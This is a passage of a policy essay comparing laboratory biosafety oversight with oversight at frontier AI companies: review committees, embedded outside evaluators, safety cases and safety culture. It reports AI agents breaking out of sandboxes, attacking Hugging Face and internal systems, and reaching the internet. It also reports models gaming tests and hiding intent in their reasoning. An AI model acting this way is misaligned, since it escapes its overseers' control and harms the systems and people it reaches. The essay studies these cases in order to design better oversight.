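Most of the evidence is about whether committees follow their own procedures. The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of institutions for their committees' minutes. Its 2004 report, *Mandate for Failure*, described committees that rarely or never met and others that would not release usable records. The group was hostile to the growth of biodefence research. Thin minutes may mean only that the secretary wrote little down, but committees that never met can't have reviewed any experiments.

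In 2007 the Sunshine Project uncovered a more serious case by requesting documents from Texas A&M University. A worker there had caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in a laboratory in 2006, and the university had not reported it. CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university paid a $1 million fine. Texas A&M had a biosafety committee throughout, so having one did not guarantee that the authorities would hear about an infection.

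Researchers have published little on whether two committees would reach the same decision about the same experiment, but there are reasons to expect differences. At a small institution, the only people who understand a particular virus may be those who want to study it. The voting rule removes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but members still review colleagues who may soon review them. The benefit of the precautions they choose from is also uncertain. In *Trust, but Verify*, a paper on the oversight of high-risk biology, Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues (2025) trace many of these precautions to the experience of individual laboratories, some of it in the American weapons programme that ended in 1969. They think some of the resulting requirements probably bring little benefit for their cost.

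Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes of their institutional biosafety committee (IBC) meetings online, so anyone can now look for committees that seldom meet or never reject a proposal. Members may respond by writing less candid minutes, and even candid minutes would not show how many accidents a committee had prevented.

### Stanford's review of AI grants

Stanford University tried tying AI research funding to a different kind of review. In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe how it worked in a grant programme run by the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants wrote a statement describing what harm their project might do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes or a conversation. The institute released the money only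 after applicants completed the process.

The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and whether datasets represented the population. Of the small sample of researchers who answered questions afterwards, 58% (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

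These results are encouraging about the burden of review and researchers' goodwill toward it, both of which biologists often complain about in their own system. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the team asked researchers for their opinions and did not measure whether the projects did less harm. The panel also relied on control of funding, as NIH does. Frontier developers pay for their own research, so no outside funder can withhold money until they answer a committee's questions.

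A developer could create a substitute internally by refusing computing time to any unapproved experiment. OpenAI already has some of the systems this would require. Its "Control Room", which manages research jobs centrally, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no stop function.

### Review inside the companies

Experts endorsed internal review well before the containment failures of 2026. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model and allow outside audits. Fewer supported letting rival companies scrutinise a model, and about 15% opposed it. The team chose participants for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so their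 near-unanimity is not surprising, and it does not show that such reviews work.

The survey's wording mostly concerned release. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and OpenAI has since moved its reviews earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that no frontier training run using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should continue without a structured safety document. Ideally each document would be a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't reach the internet and cite the results of attempts to break out. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings surprises.

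OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before each move to a new stage, and reviewers look at the safeguards as well as the model. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model to behave. Once staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's behaviour first, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work to see what the new model would do. If the evidence falls short, the company may pause training or hold back the release.

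Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. In a university, by contrast, a dean can't allow an experiment that the biosafety committee has rejected.

The board committee has more power than the advisers. It can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has campaigned over OpenAI's change of corporate structure. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for information had slowed others. These requests show that the committee sometimes intervenes, but outsiders don't know how many models it considered or what worried it, so they can't tell whether it is strict.

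Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether to go ahead with a model. Staff prepared a report on the model's abilities and safeguards and sought comments from inside and outside the company. Before going ahead, the two executives had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. They had to inform the trust but did not need its consent, which would have been a stronger check.

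Published policies also leave gaps. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used company documents and laws to describe a typical frontier developer, then looked for decisions that no named person was responsible for. They found that one person had authority to expand a model's internal use, but found no one named as having the power to pause or restrict it. They also could not find who wrote the rules that sandboxes enforce. Someone may hold these powers without the company saying so. But if a reviewer checks each change separately and nobody is responsible for the rules as a whole, the reviewer could approve a long series of small relaxations, the drift that Jens Rasmussen described in factories.

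All the reviewers in these arrangements work for the company, except the trustees and some directors. Many employees own shares in it, so those who vote against a release may lose money, whereas a biologist who votes against a colleague's experiment may lose a friend.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. Both companies had previously let outsiders test models, often just before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.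 Outsiders who see only the finished model also can't tell whether the company's monitors cover all its uses or how staff respond to an alarm.

The table compares three of the arrangements. It draws on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

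| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who, and for how long? | Six people, with continuing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| What can they see? | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, many past records and safety case documents |
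| What can they publish? | Their own risk assessments; Anthropic can't veto them but can require some redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | A report, with redactions, but no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| How can they object? | In their published reports | By explaining publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions | By appealing to executives and the board committee, which also receives the full report |

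None of these evaluators has a publicly documented right to stop an experiment. They can examine what the model did, so they can see more than most biosafety committees, which usually work from a written plan. But a laboratory needs its biosafety committee's approval before it starts an experiment, while an evaluator can only report that a company should not have started and hope that the board, the public or a government responds.

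The restrictions on Transluce matter most for the research stage. It may examine at least one internal model but can't publish what it finds, so the public would learn nothing directly about the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access the company refused.

Assessors also have limited access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the group that discovered the German wiki posts, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal chat. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve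 OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee like those who knew about the late May warning might hesitate to speak under these terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

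The arrangement at Anthropic has stronger formal terms, and METR has already published under it. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found a marked acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because the company thought it could help competitors go faster. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers therefore got a conclusion that Anthropic had not reached, but they could not check most of the reasons for it.

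Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gives METR. The last objection is the hardest to answer. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisors, because their authority comes from law. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence of independence, but it can't show what would happen if a report threatened a major release.

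### A hacking test before a committee

Suppose an AI company wants to measure how well its newest model can break into software. The team plans to turn off the safeguards that make the model refuse such tasks, then run 1,200 agents at once in a sandbox. The company has a committee of seven: two security engineers, a researcher from another team, the head of incident response, and three outsiders, one of whom works for a company the agents might attack. This hypothetical case resembles OpenAI's test.

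The committee would first ask why the team needs the full-strength version. Such tests can be worth running. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded after further evaluation that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the model had refused to try, the tests would not have revealed this ability, and OpenAI might have released Astra with weaker safeguards. But the team might learn enough from 50 agents, or find that half the tasks don't help answer a useful question.

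| Question | What the committee could require | What it could not know |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model? | Results from smaller tests and earlier versions | Abilities that appear only in long runs or when agents work together |
| Will the sandbox hold? | No route to the internet, no service that agents can use to exchange messages, and a trial attack by another team | Flaws that nobody has found yet |
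| Will staff notice trouble? | Monitoring of the model's written reasoning, with logs stored where agents can't change them | Whether the model writes down what it intends |
| Who stops the test? | An automatic stop if any agent reaches the internet, and a restart only with the committee's approval | Whether staff would follow this under pressure of time |

The committee could also ask the team to start small, as a laboratory might with a weaker organism. The arithmetic shows how little a pilot proves. If 100 agents run without an escape, the rule of three from the earlier example puts the risk per agent below about 3%. Suppose the true risk is only 0.1%. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of 1,200 escapes is

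1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

To bring that chance below 5%, the risk per agent would have to be below about 1 in 23,000, and the company would need roughly 70,000 clean runs to show that it was. The agents also may not act independently. In July, OpenAI's agents shared what they had learned, and 1,200 agents can do this much more effectively than a pilot group.

A biologist faces some of this uncertainty with an engineered virus, but usually knows its close relatives and how they spread. An AI committee would have less evidence to work from. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a model may score well on tests of its behaviour because training taught it to game them. OpenAI's *Safety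 and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who tried a model built for long tasks found new kinds of failure that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI then suspended their access and wrote new evaluations.

The committee is therefore better able to set conditions than to predict the result. The condition about restarting might have mattered most at OpenAI, where the agents got back onto the internet a day after testing resumed in July. A committee would have had a chance to ask why the agents had tried to get out. It might still have said yes, as the on-call staff did on 27 June, even though the staff knew more about the agents than most committee members would have.

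Automatic stops depend less on anyone's judgement. In September, a model exploited a fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job. A committee could have decided beforehand that reaching the internet was enough reason to stop.

A committee could not review every test individually, since a developer may run many in a day and most are harmless. Under categories like NIH's, ordinary tests of a released model could need no approval, and a test with tools but normal safeguards could need only a notice. A team could need prior approval to remove safeguards from an unreleased model and let it act. A developer would have to revise the categories as its models improved, because a test that was harmless with an older model could let a more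 capable one escape.

### A committee in each company or one for the country?

A local committee knows the building, the staff and their habits. It can visit the laboratory, or read the sandbox's configuration, and answer in days. But it belongs to the institution that wants the work done. A national body could compare companies and hire specialists whom developers would not share with each other. It could also apply the same conditions to competitors, which would weaken the argument that a careful company will fall behind.

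American biology has tried mixing the two, with uneven results. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, and its original charter let institutions ask it about the risks of unusual dual-use experiments. Snyder and colleagues found that it advised on only a handful of projects, and only once the research was finished and awaiting publication. In 2012, after the board initially opposed publishing two experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, the government removed this advisory role from its charter. A national body that sees a project only at the publication stage can't prevent an accident in the laboratory, and it faces an awkward choice about whether existing results should be published.

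Snyder and colleagues would rather have a national office that answers questions early, with legal protection for scientists who follow its advice. They point to Canada, whose regulator usually helps an institution fix a problem first and penalizes it if that fails. Canada also remains productive in research.

The case for a national body is stronger in AI than in biology. The United States has hundreds of biosafety committees because hundreds of institutions do the work, and no central office could read all their proposals. Since the country has only a few frontier AI developers, a national panel could realistically review their most dangerous experiments and leave the rest to committees inside the companies, much as NIH's director must approve a few drug-resistance experiments while biosafety committees handle the others. The panel would need a law to give it a veto, because AI developers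 do not depend on federal research grants.

Some changes don't need a law. A developer could name who may pause a test, require its advisers' consent for the riskiest experiments, and publish how many it refuses. It could also give outsiders a vote. NIH reserves two committee seats for people from the surrounding community because they would be the first to suffer from a leak. If an AI model got onto the internet, that group would be the people running the vulnerable computers it reaches first. Hugging Face has experience of being in that position, and Anthropic is in early talks with it about becoming one of Anthropic's evaluators.

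## What is a safety culture, and can AI companies build one?

A committee can require a team to stop a test if an agent reaches the internet, but whoever is on duty when it happens has to decide whether to stop. That person may be unsure whether the alarm is real and may know that colleagues need the results by Monday. Their choice depends largely on the organisation's safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities its staff share.

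The nuclear industry first used the term "safety culture" to explain the Chernobyl accident, according to *Safety Culture* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2017). Investigators have since found weak safety cultures behind the loss of two space shuttles, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and many other disasters. But almost any organisation looks careless once investigators know what went wrong. To judge a culture before an accident, people need to look at behaviour: who may stop work, what happens to someone who reports a mistake, and whether warnings change plans.

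*Organizing for High Reliability* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 1999) retells a story that touches on all of these. A sailor on the American aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* lost a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine, and reported the loss. Officers diverted the airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony on deck.

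### Surveys, audits and reporting rates

Most organisations that try to measure safety culture use a questionnaire. *Survey on safety culture*, from the Swedish workplace safety organisation Prevent, asks staff whether they have enough time to work safely and whether they can point out safety failures without negative consequences. The answers measure how staff perceive their employer's safety policies and practices, which researchers call safety climate.

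Staff perceptions of safety can be much more positive than their behaviour warrants. Kumar, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Practices and Perceptions Among Laboratory Employees at a Tertiary Care Hospital*, surveyed 150 laboratory technicians at an Indian hospital. All but one said their superiors gave good guidance and support. Yet 30 ate or drank while working, and 85 thought poor knowledge of protective equipment put technicians at great risk of infection. The questionnaire also asked for the technicians' names, which would discourage them from criticising their superiors.

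Most offshore petroleum companies in Australia run perception surveys, according to *Human Factors* (2020), a paper from the industry's safety regulator, NOPSEMA. The regulator warns that the scores don't measure safety culture or reliably predict major accidents, though they can contribute to a broader analysis.

Auditors can examine behaviour more directly by watching people work, or by tracing what managers did about a problem that someone reported last year. However, staff may behave differently while an auditor is watching.

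The number of incident reports is another measure, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a laboratory has 200 near misses a year and staff report 10% of them, so the log has 20 reports. A new director thanks people who report problems and fixes those problems. The next year there are 150 near misses, but staff report 40% of them, so the log has 60 reports. Reports have tripled although the work has become safer. To distinguish this from a real decline in safety, the director could compare the log with the ventilation system's automatic records to see what share of airflow failures staff reported.

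Some evidence suggests that a good safety culture produces more incident reports. *Relationship between nurses' critical thinking disposition and patient safety incident reporting* describes a survey of 130 nurses in which those who rated their department's safety culture more highly also scored higher on incident reporting. The correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This doesn't prove that the culture caused the reporting, since conscientious nurses might score higher on both.

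### Does a better culture prevent accidents?

The evidence on safety climate is strongest for ordinary workplace injuries. In a meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) found that groups with a better safety climate tended to have fewer injuries, with a correlation of −0.24 across the 11 studies that measured climate before counting injuries.

If 100 workplaces had a good climate, 100 had a bad one, and half of the 200 had a high injury rate, a correlation of −0.24 would mean that 38 of the workplaces with a good climate and 62 of those with a bad one had high injury rates. The difference is large enough to matter, but a manager who assumed that a workplace was safe because its climate was good would often be wrong.

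Injuries predicted later safety climate slightly better than climate predicted later injuries, with a correlation of −0.29 across ten studies. People who see a colleague get hurt may conclude that their employer neglects safety. Many researchers measured climate only after the injuries happened, so some of the evidence that culture prevents accidents may instead show that accidents change how workers see their employer's commitment to safety.

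Beus and colleagues found that the most consistent predictor of later injuries was staff's perception of managers' commitment to safety (a correlation of −0.30 across ten studies). They also found that safety climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods, so a company can't rely on an old survey. Results varied so much between settings that in some the true relationship could be zero or reversed. They cite an audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. If underreporting is worst where the safety climate is worst, the real link is stronger than the measured one.

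Hospital studies give a similar but less precise picture. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 34 studies and found that better culture scores went with less harm to patients in 76% of them. That percentage doesn't show how large the effect is, and an earlier meta-analysis found no significant association. Some of the most striking results come from very small samples. One study of only seven hospitals or units found a correlation of −0.96 between scores for teamwork across hospital units and infections after colon surgery.

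Another study in the review used patients' records from 62 emergency departments instead of staff error reports. Departments with better culture scores had more near misses that someone caught in time (rate ratio 1.79, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.03). That fits with their staff being more alert, but their patients didn't suffer fewer preventable injuries.

These studies concern harm that happens often enough to count. They can't show whether a better culture makes an epidemic or a reactor meltdown less likely, because there are far too few of either to compare.

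### The explosion at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010, a chemistry student at Texas Tech University was stirring an explosive compound when it detonated. The student lost three fingers and suffered burns and an eye injury. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but has no power to punish anyone, describes the case in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011).

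The two professors in charge had set a 100-milligram limit on how much of such a compound anyone could make. They had told only some students, and assumed that senior students would tell the others. None of the students CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

The student and a newer colleague needed several batches for their tests and worried that the batches would differ, so they decided to make a single batch of about ten grams, a hundred times the limit. They didn't ask the professors, and no written rule required them to. They had found that small amounts didn't explode on impact when wet, and assumed the same was true of large amounts. The student wore goggles to break up the clumps, took them off, then went back to stir the compound once more. Both the people in the laboratory and the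 professors treated wearing goggles as a personal choice.

The research groups had a warning about three years earlier, when another student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor learned of this at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into smaller, safer amounts. Nobody reported the near miss outside the research groups or wrote a procedure to prevent another.

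The student who was later injured had seen the professor deal with the 30 grams, which makes the case more troubling than a simple failure to share information. That earlier incident had not led the lab to set a written limit, require students to ask before making a larger batch, or check that they understood the danger. Another near miss from that period, in which a student fled a reaction that was making loud bangs, led only to advice that students should stay to inform emergency responders.

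The university's safety inspectors frequently found violations in the chemistry laboratories, but often nobody corrected them. The safety office couldn't close a laboratory. It reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no direct authority over the professors. Some professors thought inspectors who told the head of department about a violation were "building a case" against them.

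After the explosion, the university moved the safety office under the vice president for research, who controlled internal research money. It put a 50-milligram limit in writing and had its biosafety committee start reviewing work with explosives. In 2014 it opened an online system that accepts anonymous reports of near misses, and it made one official responsible for making sure problems get fixed, according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. CSB accepted these steps as sufficient in 2015, but it was judging whether the university had built the system and gave no figures on whether accidents had become rarer.

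### Who deserves protection after a mistake?

Professors who think inspectors are building a case against them have a reason to hide their problems. A just culture, the approach behind aviation's reporting system, tries to remove that reason. In their 2025 proposal for overseeing high-risk biology, Snyder and colleagues describe just culture as a compromise between blaming individuals for everything and blaming only the system.

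Their proposal would match the response to the conduct. The table adds hypothetical laboratory examples.

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake that someone reports | A technician misreads a label and tells the safety office | Help to find the cause, no punishment, and a requirement to fix the problem |
| Delay, refusal or repeated failure to fix a problem | The laboratory still hasn't changed its labels after three reminders | Gradually stronger measures, up to administrative and legal penalties |
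| Recklessness or deliberate misconduct | A scientist switches off an airflow alarm to finish an experiment | Immediate punishment, which reporting does not prevent |

A laboratory protected from punishment must still comply. It must start fixing a problem as soon as someone identifies it, and the regulator follows up to check that it does. The proposal takes this partly from the Federal Aviation Administration, which made just culture part of its approach to compliance in 2015 and requires a fix even for unintentional errors. Snyder and colleagues would allow anonymous reports if someone can authenticate them. They also want safeguards against false accusations, which a rival or an opponent of the research could use to shut down a laboratory.

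Snyder and colleagues point out that aviation accident rates have fallen almost every year for a decade. That is encouraging, but rates were already falling long before 2015. They also praise the University of Texas Medical Branch, which has published every potential exposure in its research laboratories since 2002. A public list lets outsiders see what went wrong and what the laboratory changed, and a long history of minor incidents may make staff less afraid to report another.

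The hardest cases lie between an honest mistake and recklessness. Snyder and colleagues would not protect people who were negligent, but people can disagree about what counts as negligent. The Texas Tech student ignored an obvious danger by taking off the goggles, but goggles were optional in that laboratory. The professors were arguably more at fault, since they knew about the 30 grams and still hadn't written down the limit. If the university had punished only the student, others would have learned to keep quiet about large batches.

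The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June that the hacking test did not need to stop. They investigated the alarm and made a judgement that turned out to be wrong. In a just culture, the company would protect them and try to find out why continuing had seemed reasonable, but it would not protect a manager who understood the danger and ordered staff to hide it.

### Organisations that rarely fail

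High-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres, do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld found that people in these organisations treat small failures as symptoms of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to front-line work and practise recovering from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

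At OpenAI in early July 2026, people with these habits would have treated the software store's crash as a sign of an underlying problem. Before restarting the test, they would have asked why the agents were trying so hard to get out.

Critics object that the organisations in this research had stable technology and ample resources. An aircraft carrier's crew launches similar planes from the same deck thousands of times, so it knows most of what can go wrong. The navy pays for spare staff and constant training, and in peacetime an officer can halt flights to look for a lost tool without losing customers. Researchers also chose these organisations because they had good safety records. To tell how much the organisations' habits contributed to those records, researchers would need to compare them with organisations that had the same habits and still suffered disasters.

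The objection about technology applies strongly to AI. A developer may replace its best model within months, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that monitoring tuned to the old model may work poorly on the new one from its first day. Staff have little time to build the experience that a flight deck crew relies on. Money is less of a problem because frontier developers have plenty, but they fear losing time to competitors, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

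### What is known about culture inside AI companies

David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) identified three obstacles: people in AI disagreed about which risks mattered most, they had no standard safety practices, and changing a culture is difficult. The lack of standard practices is a smaller obstacle now, because the largest developers have published safety frameworks and the European code of practice sets out what a serious incident report must contain. People still disagree about risks, for example over whether OpenAI should have disclosed its agents' posts on the German wiki.

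Companies' descriptions of their own procedures are weak evidence of culture. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had plans for AI safety incidents, with thresholds for alerting senior and on-call staff. It also said that it could quickly withdraw a model, as it had when an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and at least one live emergency drill in the previous year.

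OpenAI's on-call staff responded to the alarm of 27 June 2026 but let the test continue. The company later adopted a rule that staff must pause unless they show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. This makes stopping easier for a junior employee, who no longer has to justify the interruption.

Carlucci and colleagues found that the documents frontier developers publish also don't name anyone responsible for reporting incidents. If nobody has the job in practice, an engineer who notices something odd may assume another team is dealing with it.

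#### Can staff speak up?

OpenAI has had to change how it treats staff who criticise it. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the requirement and later published its whistleblowing policy. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that no other company it rated had published its policy in full.

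Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy promised that staff could report violations of the policy anonymously and would be protected from retaliation. It also said that Anthropic would not use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

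These channels are mainly for misconduct and serious danger, and a near miss may involve neither. Nobody at Anthropic noticed Claude's April 2026 break-in until July, for instance, so nobody there could have blown the whistle on it before then. An engineer who sees an agent behaving strangely needs somewhere to report it without accusing a colleague. If staff have to contact a journalist or regulator about a safety problem, the company has usually missed an earlier chance to hear about it.

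#### Former staff and their criticism

Several people who left AI companies in 2026 criticised them publicly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

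Robinson was in a good position to see how OpenAI handled inconvenient findings, so the criticism deserves weight. But "broken" is an overall judgement that outsiders can't check, and people who resign over safety are likely to be more critical than those who stay. Those who stay may be biased in the company's favour, because many own shares in it.

A specific allegation is more useful, such as the unnamed employees' claim that OpenAI executives pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki posts. Internal messages could confirm or refute this. OpenAI's denial was about its lawyers, so it doesn't settle what executives did. If the employees were right, OpenAI discouraged people who knew about a problem from speaking up, while the carrier's officers did the opposite.

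The documented record is mixed. OpenAI paused some training only after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests before finding any similar cases of its own. Anthropic's suspension is better evidence of a healthy culture than a pause after a company's own accident, although another company's accident prompted it.

#### Measuring behaviour instead of opinions

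AI companies could measure parts of their culture more easily than laboratories can, because their computers record much of the work. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how long staff take to act on an alert, how many changes by AI agents each reviewer must check, and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules. Companies would publish summaries and give an auditor the full data in confidence, since the details could help an attacker.

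One of the problems they raise would be hard to detect with a staff survey. When an AI agent writes code, it also writes an explanation of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may check only whether the code seems to match it, and could still sincerely report being careful. An auditor could test for this by giving reviewers code with a harmless planted fault and a reassuring explanation, then counting how many notice the fault.

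Outsiders could check OpenAI's 30-minute rule in a similar way if the company published how many severe alarms led to a pause, how many were dismissed as false, and how many of the dismissed alarms later proved real. If staff dismissed nearly every severe alarm, an auditor would need to find out whether the alarms were unreliable or whether staff still felt they needed permission to stop.

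## Where does the comparison between laboratories and AI companies fail?

Reporting, review and safety culture depend on people, who forget things, cut corners and fear blame whether they work with viruses or software. The hazards of viruses and AI have less in common. Some differences make laboratory methods harder to use on AI, but a few make AI failures easier to study than laboratory accidents.

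### What people know before the work begins

Biologists can read about the SARS virus before they handle it, but a developer has to train a model before testing what it can do, and the right test may not exist yet. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it came later.

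AI models also outgrow the tests used to assess them. METR rates models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The newsletter Understanding AI gives figures of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so Claude Opus 4.6 was already three-quarters of the way to the limit. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Tests could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

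Biologists face similar uncertainty in their riskiest work. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that even experts disagree about the danger of pathogens that nobody has engineered yet. Engineered pathogens are therefore the closer parallel to a new AI model, but they are also the ones regulators have struggled with most.

AI developers have one advantage here, because they can save copies of a model during training and test each copy before continuing. But dangerous behaviour can appear quickly. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began a new stage of training for an experimental model on 7 May 2026, and an agent attacked the company's internal software store the next day. The agent's task required internet access, which it lacked. Training can therefore be hazardous before there is a finished model to assess.

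### A pathogen stays inside, but customers use the model

A laboratory succeeds if its pathogen never leaves the building, but an AI company makes money by letting as many people as possible use its model. Even a perfect sandbox can't make a model safe for customers, because they use it outside the sandbox.

Testing before release can't establish that a model is safe. Suppose testers hold 3,000 conversations with a model and none causes serious harm. By the rule of three, the rate of serious harm is probably below 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, a rate of 0.1% would mean at least 700,000 seriously harmful conversations a week.

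Drug regulators also cannot find every hazard before release. A trial with a few thousand patients can miss a rare side effect, so doctors and manufacturers keep reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale. Airlines likewise keep reporting faults in aircraft that passed every test before entering service. Both are better comparisons than a sealed laboratory for an AI system that the public already uses. An AI company may learn of problems faster than a drug company, because customers' conversations pass through its own computers. It can also withdraw a model from all those customers at once, much as a regulator can ground every aircraft of one type.

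Biological laboratories also develop products, such as live vaccines. A live vaccine contains a weakened pathogen, and regulators treat it as a medicine once it leaves the laboratory. The laboratory comparison can therefore still apply to training and testing AI models, while rules like those for medicines or aircraft apply after release. A developer would need both sets of rules, because its staff may be testing the next model while customers use the previous one.

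Monitoring after release works best when harm comes from many separate events, such as bad medical advice, and much less well when a single event could be catastrophic. A model that gives one customer what they need to make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe even if its average rate of harmful answers is low.

### Public grants and private revenue

Universities follow NIH's rules because they want NIH's money. Frontier AI developers get their money from investors and customers, and the amounts are growing fast. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 covered by the calculation, it grew at an annualized rate of eightfold.

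Eightfold growth a year is about 19% a month. If a pause kept a company's sales flat for a month while the rest of the industry grew at that rate, its sales would end the month about 16% lower than they would have been. The company would also have less to spend on computing power for its next model. A university laboratory that closes for a month may lose a publication or annoy a funder, but it doesn't usually fall behind this fast.

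Competition also makes developers more secretive. Biologists build their careers by publishing their methods, whereas AI companies increasingly treat theirs as trade secrets. Evidence that would help an outsider judge how fast the risk is growing could also help a competitor, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrate.

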